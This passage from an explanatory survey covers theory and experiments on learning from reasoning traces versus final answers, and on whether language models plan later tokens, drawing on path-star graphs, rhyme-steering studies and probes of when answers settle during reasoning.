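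On the order of d² examples are enough to learn from final answers alone, whatever the length of the trace. The difficulty is finding weights that fit those examples. The intermediate bits are missing and depend on the same unknown weights, so the learner no longer has a list of simple inequalities to solve. Joshi and colleagues prove that no method can learn these rules from final answers in polynomial time, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. The circuits resemble those that define TC⁰, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that they are hard to learn. Joshi and colleagues consider the reduction in computation perhaps the greatest advantage of training on traces.

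All these theorems assume that one rule generated the traces and that the learner chooses from a set of rules that includes it. They show how much easier it is to learn from steps when the content reading is true of the training data, but not that a transformer trained on ordinary text has learned such a rule.

### When the length of the trace matters

The effect of T also depends on whether the rule is random and on who chooses the questions:

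| Setting | Learning from full traces | Learning from final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of fixed rules | No dependence on T | No dependence on T |
| Fixed rules with finite VC dimension | No dependence on T | From none to proportional to T |
| Questions chosen to cause mistakes | No dependence on T | From none to proportional to log T |
| Rules that choose tokens at random | Sometimes proportional to T | Up to about T/ε times as many examples as with traces |

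The last row is closest to how language models generate text. When a rule assigns probabilities to tokens, a trace shows only one random draw at each position. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, study how well a learner can then estimate the probability that the last token is 1. This is the marginal answer distribution. For a trace of two tokens,

q(x) = p(x) p(x1) + (1 − p(x)) p(x0)

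where p(x) is the probability of writing 1 after the text x, and x1 is that text with a 1 added. The 0.69 in the earlier puzzle came from the same kind of sum.

For a trace of T tokens, learning the step probabilities to within ε/T is enough to estimate the answer's probability to within ε. Doron-Arad and colleagues measure error by KL divergence, which compares two distributions. The answer's divergence can't exceed the sum of the divergences of the individual steps. With 1,000 tokens, the average step may therefore need to be 1,000 times as accurate as the final estimate. For some sets of rules, the number of traces must grow in proportion to T.

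Traces still have a large advantage for a random version of the linear threshold rule, in which the weighted sum of the last d bits sets the probability of a 1. When traces are d² tokens long, about d/ε full traces are enough to learn the rule, but about d²/ε final answers are necessary, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rule can also be learned from traces in polynomial time, which is impossible from final answers if a standard problem about finding patterns in noisy bits is as hard as researchers believe.

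The row about mistakes comes from *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026), where the learner answers one question at a time and an opponent chooses each question to cause as many mistakes as possible. If the opponent can force at most k mistakes on the one-step rule, the limit for final answers is also k, for any T, when the learner gets full traces as feedback. The limit is on the order of k log(kT) when the learner gets only the correct final answers. For linear thresholds, however, seeing the steps doesn't reduce the worst case by much, because the best learner makes on the order of d² mistakes under either kind of feedback.

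Length matters in another way once a model has learned an imperfect rule. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, split the error of a reasoned answer into two parts:

error ≤ error on the last step after correct earlier steps + effect of earlier mistakes

Their example is 7 × 26. The model works out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. It may never have seen a two-digit multiplication in training, but each of these steps is familiar. Suppose its only mistake is to compute 7 × 2 as 15. It then gets 150 and finally 192. The last step is still correct for its inputs, so the first part of the error is zero. The answer is off by 10 because the multiplication by ten enlarged the original error of 1.

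Zhang and colleagues prove that the effect of earlier mistakes can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error of size e, the total after 20 steps is below 2e for a = 1/2, exactly 20e for a = 1, and about a million times e for a = 2. This result is compatible with the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues, which assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. With enough examples, the learner then gets a predictor that makes no mistake on most traces, so those traces contain no error to multiply.

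### When the first step depends on the end

In the traces so far, every token follows from the text before it by a fairly simple rule. But in many real tasks, the right first step depends on how the solution ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a minimal example of this called the path-star task.

A path-star graph has several arms of equal length that start at one central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the centre and a target node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the nodes from the centre to the target. Suppose node 7 is the centre of a graph with two arms, one running 7, 3, 9, 4 and the other 7, 5, 1, 8. If the target is 8, the correct output is 7, 5, 1, 8. To choose 5 over 3, the model must either follow both arms outwards or trace the connections back from 8.

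The rest of the path is much easier to predict during training, because the network is always given the correct earlier nodes. When it has to predict the node after 5, it can look up the connection that starts at 5 and copy the node it leads to, which is 1. This works for every later node and doesn't require information about where the arm ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements.

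Once the network has learned to copy, only the first choice still provides a training signal for search, and that signal is weak. To get the 5 by tracing back from the target, the network has to do every step of the search correctly, and a search with one wrong step usually does no better than one with five wrong steps. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, the network would face 100,000 combinations with almost no indication of which were close to correct.

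Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of model on up to 200,000 graphs: small transformers starting from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network with a different design. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would (50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five). However, they had learned to copy the rest of an arm once it was chosen for them. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many arms.

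The error here occurs at the first decision, for which the network has never learned the right probabilities. This differs from the familiar objection that small errors accumulate over a long text. Checking the output and trying again would eventually find the correct arm, but only by trial and error.

Two changes to the training support this explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless repeated token, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Without the shortcut, it failed to fit even the training data on most graphs. On some of the easier graphs, it solved the task, including the first choice. In one run, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the target.

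In the other change, the network wrote the path in reverse, from the target to the centre. Each node then follows from the previous one by a single lookup, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. The positive theorems therefore still hold. The reversed path supplies the steps needed to choose the first node after the centre. The ordinary training text leaves these steps out, so the network has to predict that node as a final answer.

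### Too much help during training

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect more complicated planning, such as writing a story whose backstory prepares its resolution. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, rejects this as unfounded or at least very limited. He confirmed that small transformers fail the original task, even on graphs with only nine nodes. He then found several small changes that let them learn it, most of which keep ordinary next-token training:

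- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes during training
- training with targets from anywhere on the arm, while still testing with its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

Copying is still possible in some of these versions, so Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only cause of the failure. In his view, all the successful changes give the network smaller versions of the same search. If the target is the node right after the first choice, the network has to trace back only one connection. It can learn this and then learn to trace back two connections, then three.

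The original task gives so much help that the networks never have to solve the smaller versions. The training text supplies the previous node and the prompt lists its connection to the next one, so the networks can simply look up every later token. Frydenlund calls this help "adulterated" supervision. The order of the connections in the prompt also matters. The networks learned the task without any of the other changes when each arm's connections appeared in sequence, even though they were still mixed with those of other arms.

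He also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the networks first had to write down the first and last nodes of each arm. They often identified the correct first node but couldn't follow the arm to its end, which requires no choice. Only four of 80 runs succeeded.

None of his methods kept working as the graphs grew, and he tested graphs with at most five arms of 15 nodes each. He also doesn't explain why networks need the smaller versions of the search. His results refute the claim that next-token training cannot learn this kind of look-ahead. They also confirm that this training can fail to learn a simple method when the texts don't build up to it, and giving the network more correct tokens can make this worse.

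### A product before its factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the same point with an example from ordinary text. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes, such as 8051, 83, 97. The list's author could start with 83 and 97 and multiply them, but a network that reads from left to right has to predict 83 right after 8051, which means factoring the number. It can then find 97 by division.

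Predicting the next token can be far harder than producing the text was. For example, a table might list products of large primes, each followed by its factors. Making the table only takes multiplication, which is easy even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Predicting the factors from the product requires factoring, and no fast way to do that for such large numbers on an ordinary computer is publicly known. The model also has to predict the answer directly, because the table contains no intermediate steps. If the columns were reversed, the same data would train the model to multiply.

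The example describes what a network would have to do to minimize the loss, but a network may not learn to do it. One commenter in an online discussion of the example compared it to a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A trained player that wins a third of its games has learned to guess. Likewise, a network that can't factor a large number will spread its probability over plausible primes, and the loss on that token will stay high.

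These cases count against the content reading as a general claim. The next token belongs to a manageable step of reasoning only if the author wrote the reasoning in an order that leads to the result, and many authors don't. A textbook solution to an integral may open with "substitute u = x² + 1", which its author chose after seeing how the rest would work out. To predict that expression, a network has to work out some of the later steps in advance, recall a similar solution or guess. The small networks in the path-star experiments guessed. The next section discusses whether large models look ahead in such cases, which is an empirical question about their internal states.

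The explanation based on content works better where the intermediate results come first, as in the reversed paths. The advantage then comes from how people arranged the text, as in the argument from training data.

### Which steps are easiest to predict

Traces can differ in how easy they are to learn even when they all put every intermediate result in a usable order. One reason is that people solve the same problem in different ways. MathInstruct, a collection of worked mathematics problems, combines 13 sets of solutions. Some explain the steps in words, while others are computer programs. Each style may be easy to learn by itself.

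Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that combining just two styles of reasoning can make learning hard again. Both sources in their model always give correct traces and the same final answers, but their intermediate steps differ. Each source covers different questions, and each training trace is labeled with its source, so the learner can learn the two styles separately. But the training data shows each style only on certain kinds of questions, so the learner may have no way to tell which style is reliable for a new one. If it is hard enough to predict which source covers a question, no polynomial-time method can answer noticeably better than guessing. The proof uses linear thresholds and again rests on cryptographic assumptions.

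The learner can avoid the problem if it is allowed one answer in each style and is marked right when either is correct. It can also succeed if it can choose which questions to request traces for and which sources they come from. When the sources are mixed without labels, a small set of traces filtered to a single style can be more useful than a very large mixture. Correct steps alone therefore don't make a trace easy to learn from, because the learner must also be able to predict which steps a solution will take.

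Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, tested the effect of the order of steps directly. They trained small transformers from scratch to find the cheapest route through a graph with up to seven layers of nodes. Each line of a trace states a partial route and its total cost, and extends an earlier route by one node. The researchers compared three ways of ordering this work:

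| Order of exploration | Average number of steps | Result on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each layer before the next | 33 | Second best |
| Choose the next extension at random | 43 | Worst |
| Extend the deepest route first | 58 | Best |

The layer-by-layer order is the efficient one because it finds the lowest-cost route to each node before continuing from that node. The depth-first order often reaches a node by a higher-cost route, continues from there, and has to recalculate the later costs when it finds a better route. All three kinds of trace contain correct costs and lead to an optimal route.

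Every model in this comparison trained on the same number of tokens. Since depth-first traces are longer, the model trained on them saw about a third fewer graphs, but it still did best. Its lead was even larger when the models saw equal numbers of graphs. A model trained without traces failed to learn a rule that worked on the larger graphs, even with about 340,000 examples.

Longer traces alone don't explain the result, because the random order also took more steps than the efficient one and did worse. Writing each step of the efficient traces twice in a row raised the average to 65 steps and slightly lowered accuracy. When the researchers instead repeated steps at random points, the model often fell into loops. It averaged 231 steps and found the best route only 18% of the time when it always chose the most probable token. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities reduced the average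 to 74 steps and raised accuracy to 81%.

Alberghi and colleagues think the depth-first traces are easier to learn because each line usually continues the one before it. In the layer-by-layer traces, the next line may extend any of several routes from much earlier in the text. Consistent with this, the model's average confidence in its next token was highest for the depth-first traces and lowest for the random order.

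Confidence is only indirect evidence, because even a perfect predictor would be less confident about traces that contain more arbitrary choices. The generation method also accounts for part of the difference, since sampling raised the random-order model's accuracy from 82% to as much as 87%. The main experiments used a three-layer network with 28.5 million parameters on a single artificial task, so other tasks or larger models might favour a different order.

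## Whether models prepare for later tokens

A network may have to look ahead to predict the opening of some solutions, such as the substitution in an integral. Next-token training can encourage this because each prediction also trains the computations at earlier positions. Researchers have measured how much this effect matters, and they have changed models' internal states partway through a text to test whether the models choose later words in advance.

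### How later tokens train earlier positions

Suppose a training text contains "The product of 48 and 76, as readers can check, is 3,648". The network doesn't need the product to predict "as readers can check". But when it predicts the number, attention lets it use its internal results from all the earlier positions. If it had already started multiplying while predicting that phrase, it could predict 3,648 more accurately.

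Training can find this improvement because it follows the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The loss on "3,648" depends on the internal results the network reads from earlier positions, and therefore on the computations that produced them. So when the network predicts poorly after "is", training also changes how it processes "as readers can check".

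Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum over pairs of positions. They start with an imaginary network that has a separate copy of the weights for each position. Let θᵢ be the copy at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss on the prediction at position j. Attention only reads backwards, so ℓⱼ depends on θ₁ to θⱼ but on no later copy. A real network has a single set of weights θ, and its gradient adds up the contributions of all the copies:

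∇_θ (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

With three positions, the terms are:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | ∇_{θ₁} ℓ₁ | ∇_{θ₁} ℓ₂ | ∇_{θ₁} ℓ₃ |
| Weights at position 2 | 0 | ∇_{θ₂} ℓ₂ | ∇_{θ₂} ℓ₃ |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇_{θ₃} ℓ₃ |

The diagonal terms train each position to predict its own next token. The off-diagonal terms, where j is greater than i, train it to compute internal results that help with later predictions. A text with 64 positions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, although many of the off-diagonal terms may be tiny. The objective reading is right that pretraining scores only next-token predictions, but the resulting network may still prepare for later tokens.

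### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier experiments had found that a network's internal states contain some information about tokens several positions ahead. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless for the next token but useful for later ones. For example, it might work out part of a multiplication while reading the words "as readers can check". Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the information that helps the network predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of France", information about the tower's location helps the network predict "Paris" and, a few words later, "France".

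To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained networks without the off-diagonal terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic network can still read its internal results at earlier positions, but training never adjusts those results to make them more useful later. The "myopia gap", the difference in loss between the best myopic network and the best ordinary one, is small if breadcrumbs are enough.

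The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch, which is on with probability p. When the switch is off, the network only has to output x. When it is on, the network has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A good method is to compute and store one sine at every position, whether or not a later position will need it, and add up ten stored values when the switch is on. Myopic training doesn't encourage storing the sines, so a myopic network would have to compute all ten at once.

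With p = 0.3, a two-layer network reached a loss of 0.0030 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the myopic network had learned very little. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network computed the sine of the current number in its first layer. The ordinary network learned to do this even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines never contribute to an answer. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network.

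The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Its loss was 0.12 higher than the ordinary network's, so it typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. It did better than the ordinary network at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but fell behind as the text got longer.

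Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the ordinary network's predictions of the next one. Wu and colleagues trained another network to predict only the next token, using the ordinary network's internal states from earlier positions. This network could benefit from any preparation in those states without doing any itself, yet its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

Among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap increased with size. Wu and colleagues continued training these models from existing checkpoints because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The myopic versions therefore started with whatever pre-caching ordinary training had taught them, which may have made the gap look smaller. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so these experiments can't measure preparation over a long solution.

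Wu and colleagues also trained networks to multiply and found evidence that the useful computation at filler tokens comes from pre-caching. This fits the gradient argument, since a network doesn't need to multiply to predict the next filler token.

### Which features help with look-ahead

A network can also compute something useless for the next token without pre-caching it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a network uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute a feature (a pattern in its internal states that represents some piece of information) because the feature helps at one position, it may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. They therefore divide the gradient into three parts:

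- direct: the effect of the feature on the next token
- pre-cached: its effect on later tokens through attention
- shared: everything the weights learn from predictions that don't use this feature at this position

In one experiment, a transformer learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the network doesn't yet need their contents to make its prediction. It represented these squares less accurately than the others but still better than chance. The direct part had no clear effect on how the network learned these squares, while the pre-cached and shared parts both helped.

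Removing pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 in tiny language models that Rofin and colleagues trained on children's stories. This increase is far larger than GPT-2's, although the texts and networks differ too much for a direct comparison. Probes recovered parts of speech and other grammatical information about equally well with or without pre-caching. The networks evidently needed pre-caching for something else, possibly for information about how far into the story a passage came.

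Retraining a larger model was too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B they removed one feature at a time from its internal states at a given position. They then compared how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

A high Q suggests that pre-caching maintains the feature. Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the model's internal states, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the map used. Features with a higher Q contributed less to the map at every distance. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, because the features that help most with the next token also contribute most to look-ahead.

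The result probably explains much of the look-ahead that a linear map can detect, such as the end of a common phrase. But a linear map may miss features that affect later tokens only after the network has processed them further. Features with a very high or very low Q were especially likely to relate to code and other formal structure. When the researchers strengthened high-Q features, the model wrote more code and punctuation. So Gemma may well prepare for some later tokens, even though the most easily read information consists mostly of breadcrumbs.

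### Choosing a rhyme a line ahead

Rhyme is a convenient test of look-ahead because the first line of a couplet limits which word can end the second line, many tokens later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also changes the preceding words so that they lead up to the later word. For example, if a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this later causes it to write "Austin", that is only forward planning, because the model can predict the "is" in between without knowing which city is the capital.

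The best-known evidence for both kinds comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed as well as the last word.

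The researchers also inserted features for words that the model had not planned, such as "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they tried the intervention at each position in turn, and it worked only at the newline. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

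In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states at the end of 85 first lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and subtracted one average from the other. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the internal state at a single token of a new poem, which steered the model from one rhyme to the other. For most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

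In one example, Gemma2 9B continued the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words like "pain", the end of the second line became "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" already lead towards "rain".

To measure this effect, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to complete the text, so only the words in the middle could lead it to the rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, the words in the middle led the model to the new rhyme about as strongly as they had led it to the original one.

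The steering results by themselves are weaker evidence. For most models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, and changing the internal state at "brick" is a lot like replacing the word. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line could still use the altered state to rhyme with "pain". The change in the middle of the line counts against that explanation.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the first line, which brought in information about the rhyming sound. Steering the features that represent this sound changed the rhyme in about 40% of the larger models' couplets. But the steered models reached the new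 rhyme equally often whether the rest of the second line came from a steered or an unsteered run.

The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the steered first line in the prompt, so it could produce the new rhyme regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed it, so even a small contribution from those words could show up. Together, though, the studies suggest that most open models plan a few words before the rhyme rather than the whole line. In Gemma2 9B, the rhyme was carried by attention heads, parallel units that bring information from earlier positions, and these mostly affected predictions towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

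### Where the plan is stored

If a model chooses a rhyme before writing the second line, it might store the choice at the newline, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to test whether information about the rhyme was present, then replaced internal states to test whether the models used it.

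In the largest model of each family, probes of the model's internal state at the newline could often identify the rhyme, even though the rhyming word came about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes for a token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies.

For the second test, Ma and Rui ran a model on two poems whose first lines had different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the internal states at one token from the second poem into the first and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". These are the results when they replaced the states in all layers at once:

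| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word's states | New rhyme after replacing the newline's states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word stopped having much effect around layer 30, and the newline began to have a strong effect. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only what these heads transferred produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. The test used only five pairs of poems, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is very large.

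The other models kept reading the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the information at their newlines may have been a by-product of attention to that word. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) similarly argues that a successful probe supports only the claim that internal states contain information about a possible future, not that the model actively worked it out or that it influenced what the model did.

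A model can still plan without storing the plan at the newline. It could read "fright" again at every word of the second line and choose each word to lead toward a rhyme. The replacement tests show where the information comes from, but not how early the model begins to use it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the effect at the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He suppressed features for the natural rhyme and strengthened a feature for another word. The most striking result came from Gemma 2 2B, where that other word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts. In one poem that called for a rhyme with "about", he strengthened the feature for "around", and the model wrote "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the new word but still rhymes with "about".

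Jacopin found his features by searching for patterns that make the model output particular words, a method that could miss a more abstract plan. So he also copied the model's entire internal state at the newline between poems that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This makes a plan at the newline unlikely in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which he could run the test. But the poem still contained its original rhyme word, which the model could read directly, as most of Ma and Rui's models did. Jacopin doesn't treat the result as proof that small models improvise their rhymes.

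### Plans that change

Even when early internal states contain information about later tokens, the model may end up writing something else. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that a model's first plan depends heavily on general expectations, because a prompt written by a person differs from the model's own text. As the model adds its own text, the plan shifts to fit the task better and then settles.

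In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. Each model did this 69 times with different starting values, and the researchers tried to predict later guesses from its internal states. Near the start of the sequence, the states at a comma predicted the third number after it poorly. Later in the sequence, they explained nearly 80% of the variation in that number for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

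This fits a plan that shifts and then settles, but other explanations are possible. The models always chose the most probable token, which often leads to repeating patterns. Repetition would also make later numbers easier to predict. With only 69 sequences and thousands of internal values to choose from, the predictions may reflect chance patterns. Poor predictions near the start could also mean that the models had no plan yet, rather than one they later dropped.

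In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 random numbers from a bell curve and asked them to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved close to 10. When they gave it 64 of its own numbers instead, the first new one averaged 9.4, as their theory predicts. But across the seven means they tried, this change significantly reduced Llama's initial error for three and increased it for two. It made no significant difference for Qwen at any of the seven.

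The evidence for the proposed cause is therefore mixed, and Yan and colleagues didn't test ordinary prose or reasoning. Still, the initial errors show that a model's first outputs can point in a different direction from the rest. This matters for the computation reading because an answer that a probe finds early in a solution may be provisional.

### A planned word and a calculated answer

The rhyme experiments are also relevant to the computation reading because they show that some models use information about a later word before writing it. They are consistent with the content reading, since a rule for choosing the next step can depend on a rhyme.

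A rhyme can take little computation to find even when it is many tokens away. A network can get from "grab it" to "rabbit" by a single association, however many words come between them. But finding the order of five books after 1,000 rearrangements takes a long chain of operations, each depending on the one before, even if the answer is only a few tokens away. Planning the end of a line of verse therefore doesn't show that a network can compute the result of a long calculation in advance.

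Hanna and Ameisen used grammar to test for shorter plans. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". Qwen-3 14B usually got such cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in 4B and 8B models that had chosen the wrong article.

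In another of their tests, the model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because only one dog remains. It has to do the subtraction before it writes the verb, one token before the number. Qwen-3 14B usually managed this, so the computation reading is false for at least some one-step problems. Smaller models could calculate the number but often wrote the wrong verb before it, as in "there are 1 dog".

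Pretraining may do little to correct such mistakes. If the network predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input for the next prediction, which makes "accountant" easier to predict. The shortcut in the path-star task works similarly. A model trained on its own output has to continue from any wrong article it produces, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on it to plan.

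## When the final answer is settled during reasoning

Qwen-3 14B finished its subtraction one token early, but a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so a model could reach its answer much earlier and write the rest as explanation. To find where the answer settles, researchers use probes, forced answer completion, and sampling of many continuations from a partial trace. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the methods measure different things.

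### What each method measures

Suppose a model has to say whether the digit 7 appears an odd or an even number of times in 4 7 1 7 7 2. It goes through the digits one by one, keeping a running count, and never makes a mistake, so it always answers "odd".

Sampling continuations from a point in the trace, for example the third digit, estimates the prefix answer distribution, which is the marginal distribution over final answers given the trace so far. Every continuation ends in "odd", so the estimated probability of "odd" is 100%. It was also 100% before the model had counted anything, because a reliable procedure fixes the answer long before the model has worked it out.

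Forced answer completion makes the model answer right after the third digit. This measures the direct answer distribution, with the partial trace as part of the prompt. The model has written that there is one 7 so far, and it has to count the other three digits internally. If it can't, it will get only about half of such questions right. The request for an answer also starts new computation, so a correct forced answer shows that the model could work out the answer at this point, but not that it had already done so before the request.

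A probe predicts the answer from the model's internal state at one position, so it can detect only information that is present there in a form the probe can use. It does not measure either distribution. In the example, it would do no better than chance until the model had the total.

A probe can also succeed simply because the trace already contains the answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found this problem in his earlier work on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token. His probes predicted whether the model would solve a logic puzzle, using everything it wrote before the line with its final answer. But in 56% of its responses, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

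Kirin repeated the test using only the first 48 tokens of each answer, and only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Given one answer that would turn out right and one that would turn out wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Some of the probe's advantage came from detecting hard questions, but it still scored the right answer higher 74% of the time when both answers were to the same question. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information in the internal states was also in the text.

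### Probes along the whole trace

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, which found exact answers only near the end of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues used a probe called Tele-Lens, which transforms an internal state with a small trained network and passes the result through the model's output layer. They trained a separate probe for each layer and applied the probes throughout reasoning traces from 12 tasks, which ranged from commonsense questions to competition mathematics. Every task had a fixed set of possible answers.

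The experiments used Qwen3-32B as released and a 7B Qwen2.5 model trained for the study with reinforcement learning on these tasks. This training made the 7B model's traces about a tenth as long as Qwen3's. The paper treats the trained model as an upper limit on planning because it had learned a stable way to solve each task.

One of the tasks was parity, the counting problem in the example above. These are the probabilities that the probes gave to the correct answer:

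| Position in the trace | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

When one digit is left to count in the parity task, the answer depends only on the running count and that digit, which is in the question. The model could have computed the answer one step early, but the probe found no sign that it had. In another task, which asks whether two points lie on the same loop in a list of connections, the probe found the answer only after the trace had followed a complete path or loop. Both results support the computation reading for tasks that need a long chain of operations. A probe can miss information stored in an unusual form, but this one readily detected the parity once the model had finished counting.

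On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probes beat chance within the first few tokens of the trace, although their accuracy became stable only near the end. On almost all tasks, the early guess was less accurate than the same model's answer with thinking mode off, and it trailed the model's answer after reasoning by much more. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression based on familiar patterns rather than the result of a plan. The comparison is slightly biased towards this conclusion, because a probe reads one layer at one position, while a direct answer uses the whole network.

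The signal is rough but still useful. Xu and colleagues had the models skip the trace whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions, but never on the parity task. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

They also trained probes to predict the next eight tokens of the trace. For the trained 7B model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often for later ones. The probes stayed accurate further ahead only on tasks such as parity, where the traces follow a fixed pattern. Qwen3-32B's tokens were much harder to predict on every task.

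If a model planned its whole solution in advance, probes at the start of a trace should be able to predict roughly how long the trace will be. But on most tasks, they predicted its length poorly. They did well on parity and on a task about sums of number sequences, where a longer question leads to a longer trace. In the loop task, the length depends on the path between the two points, and the predictions were unreliable.

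### Answers that stay the same

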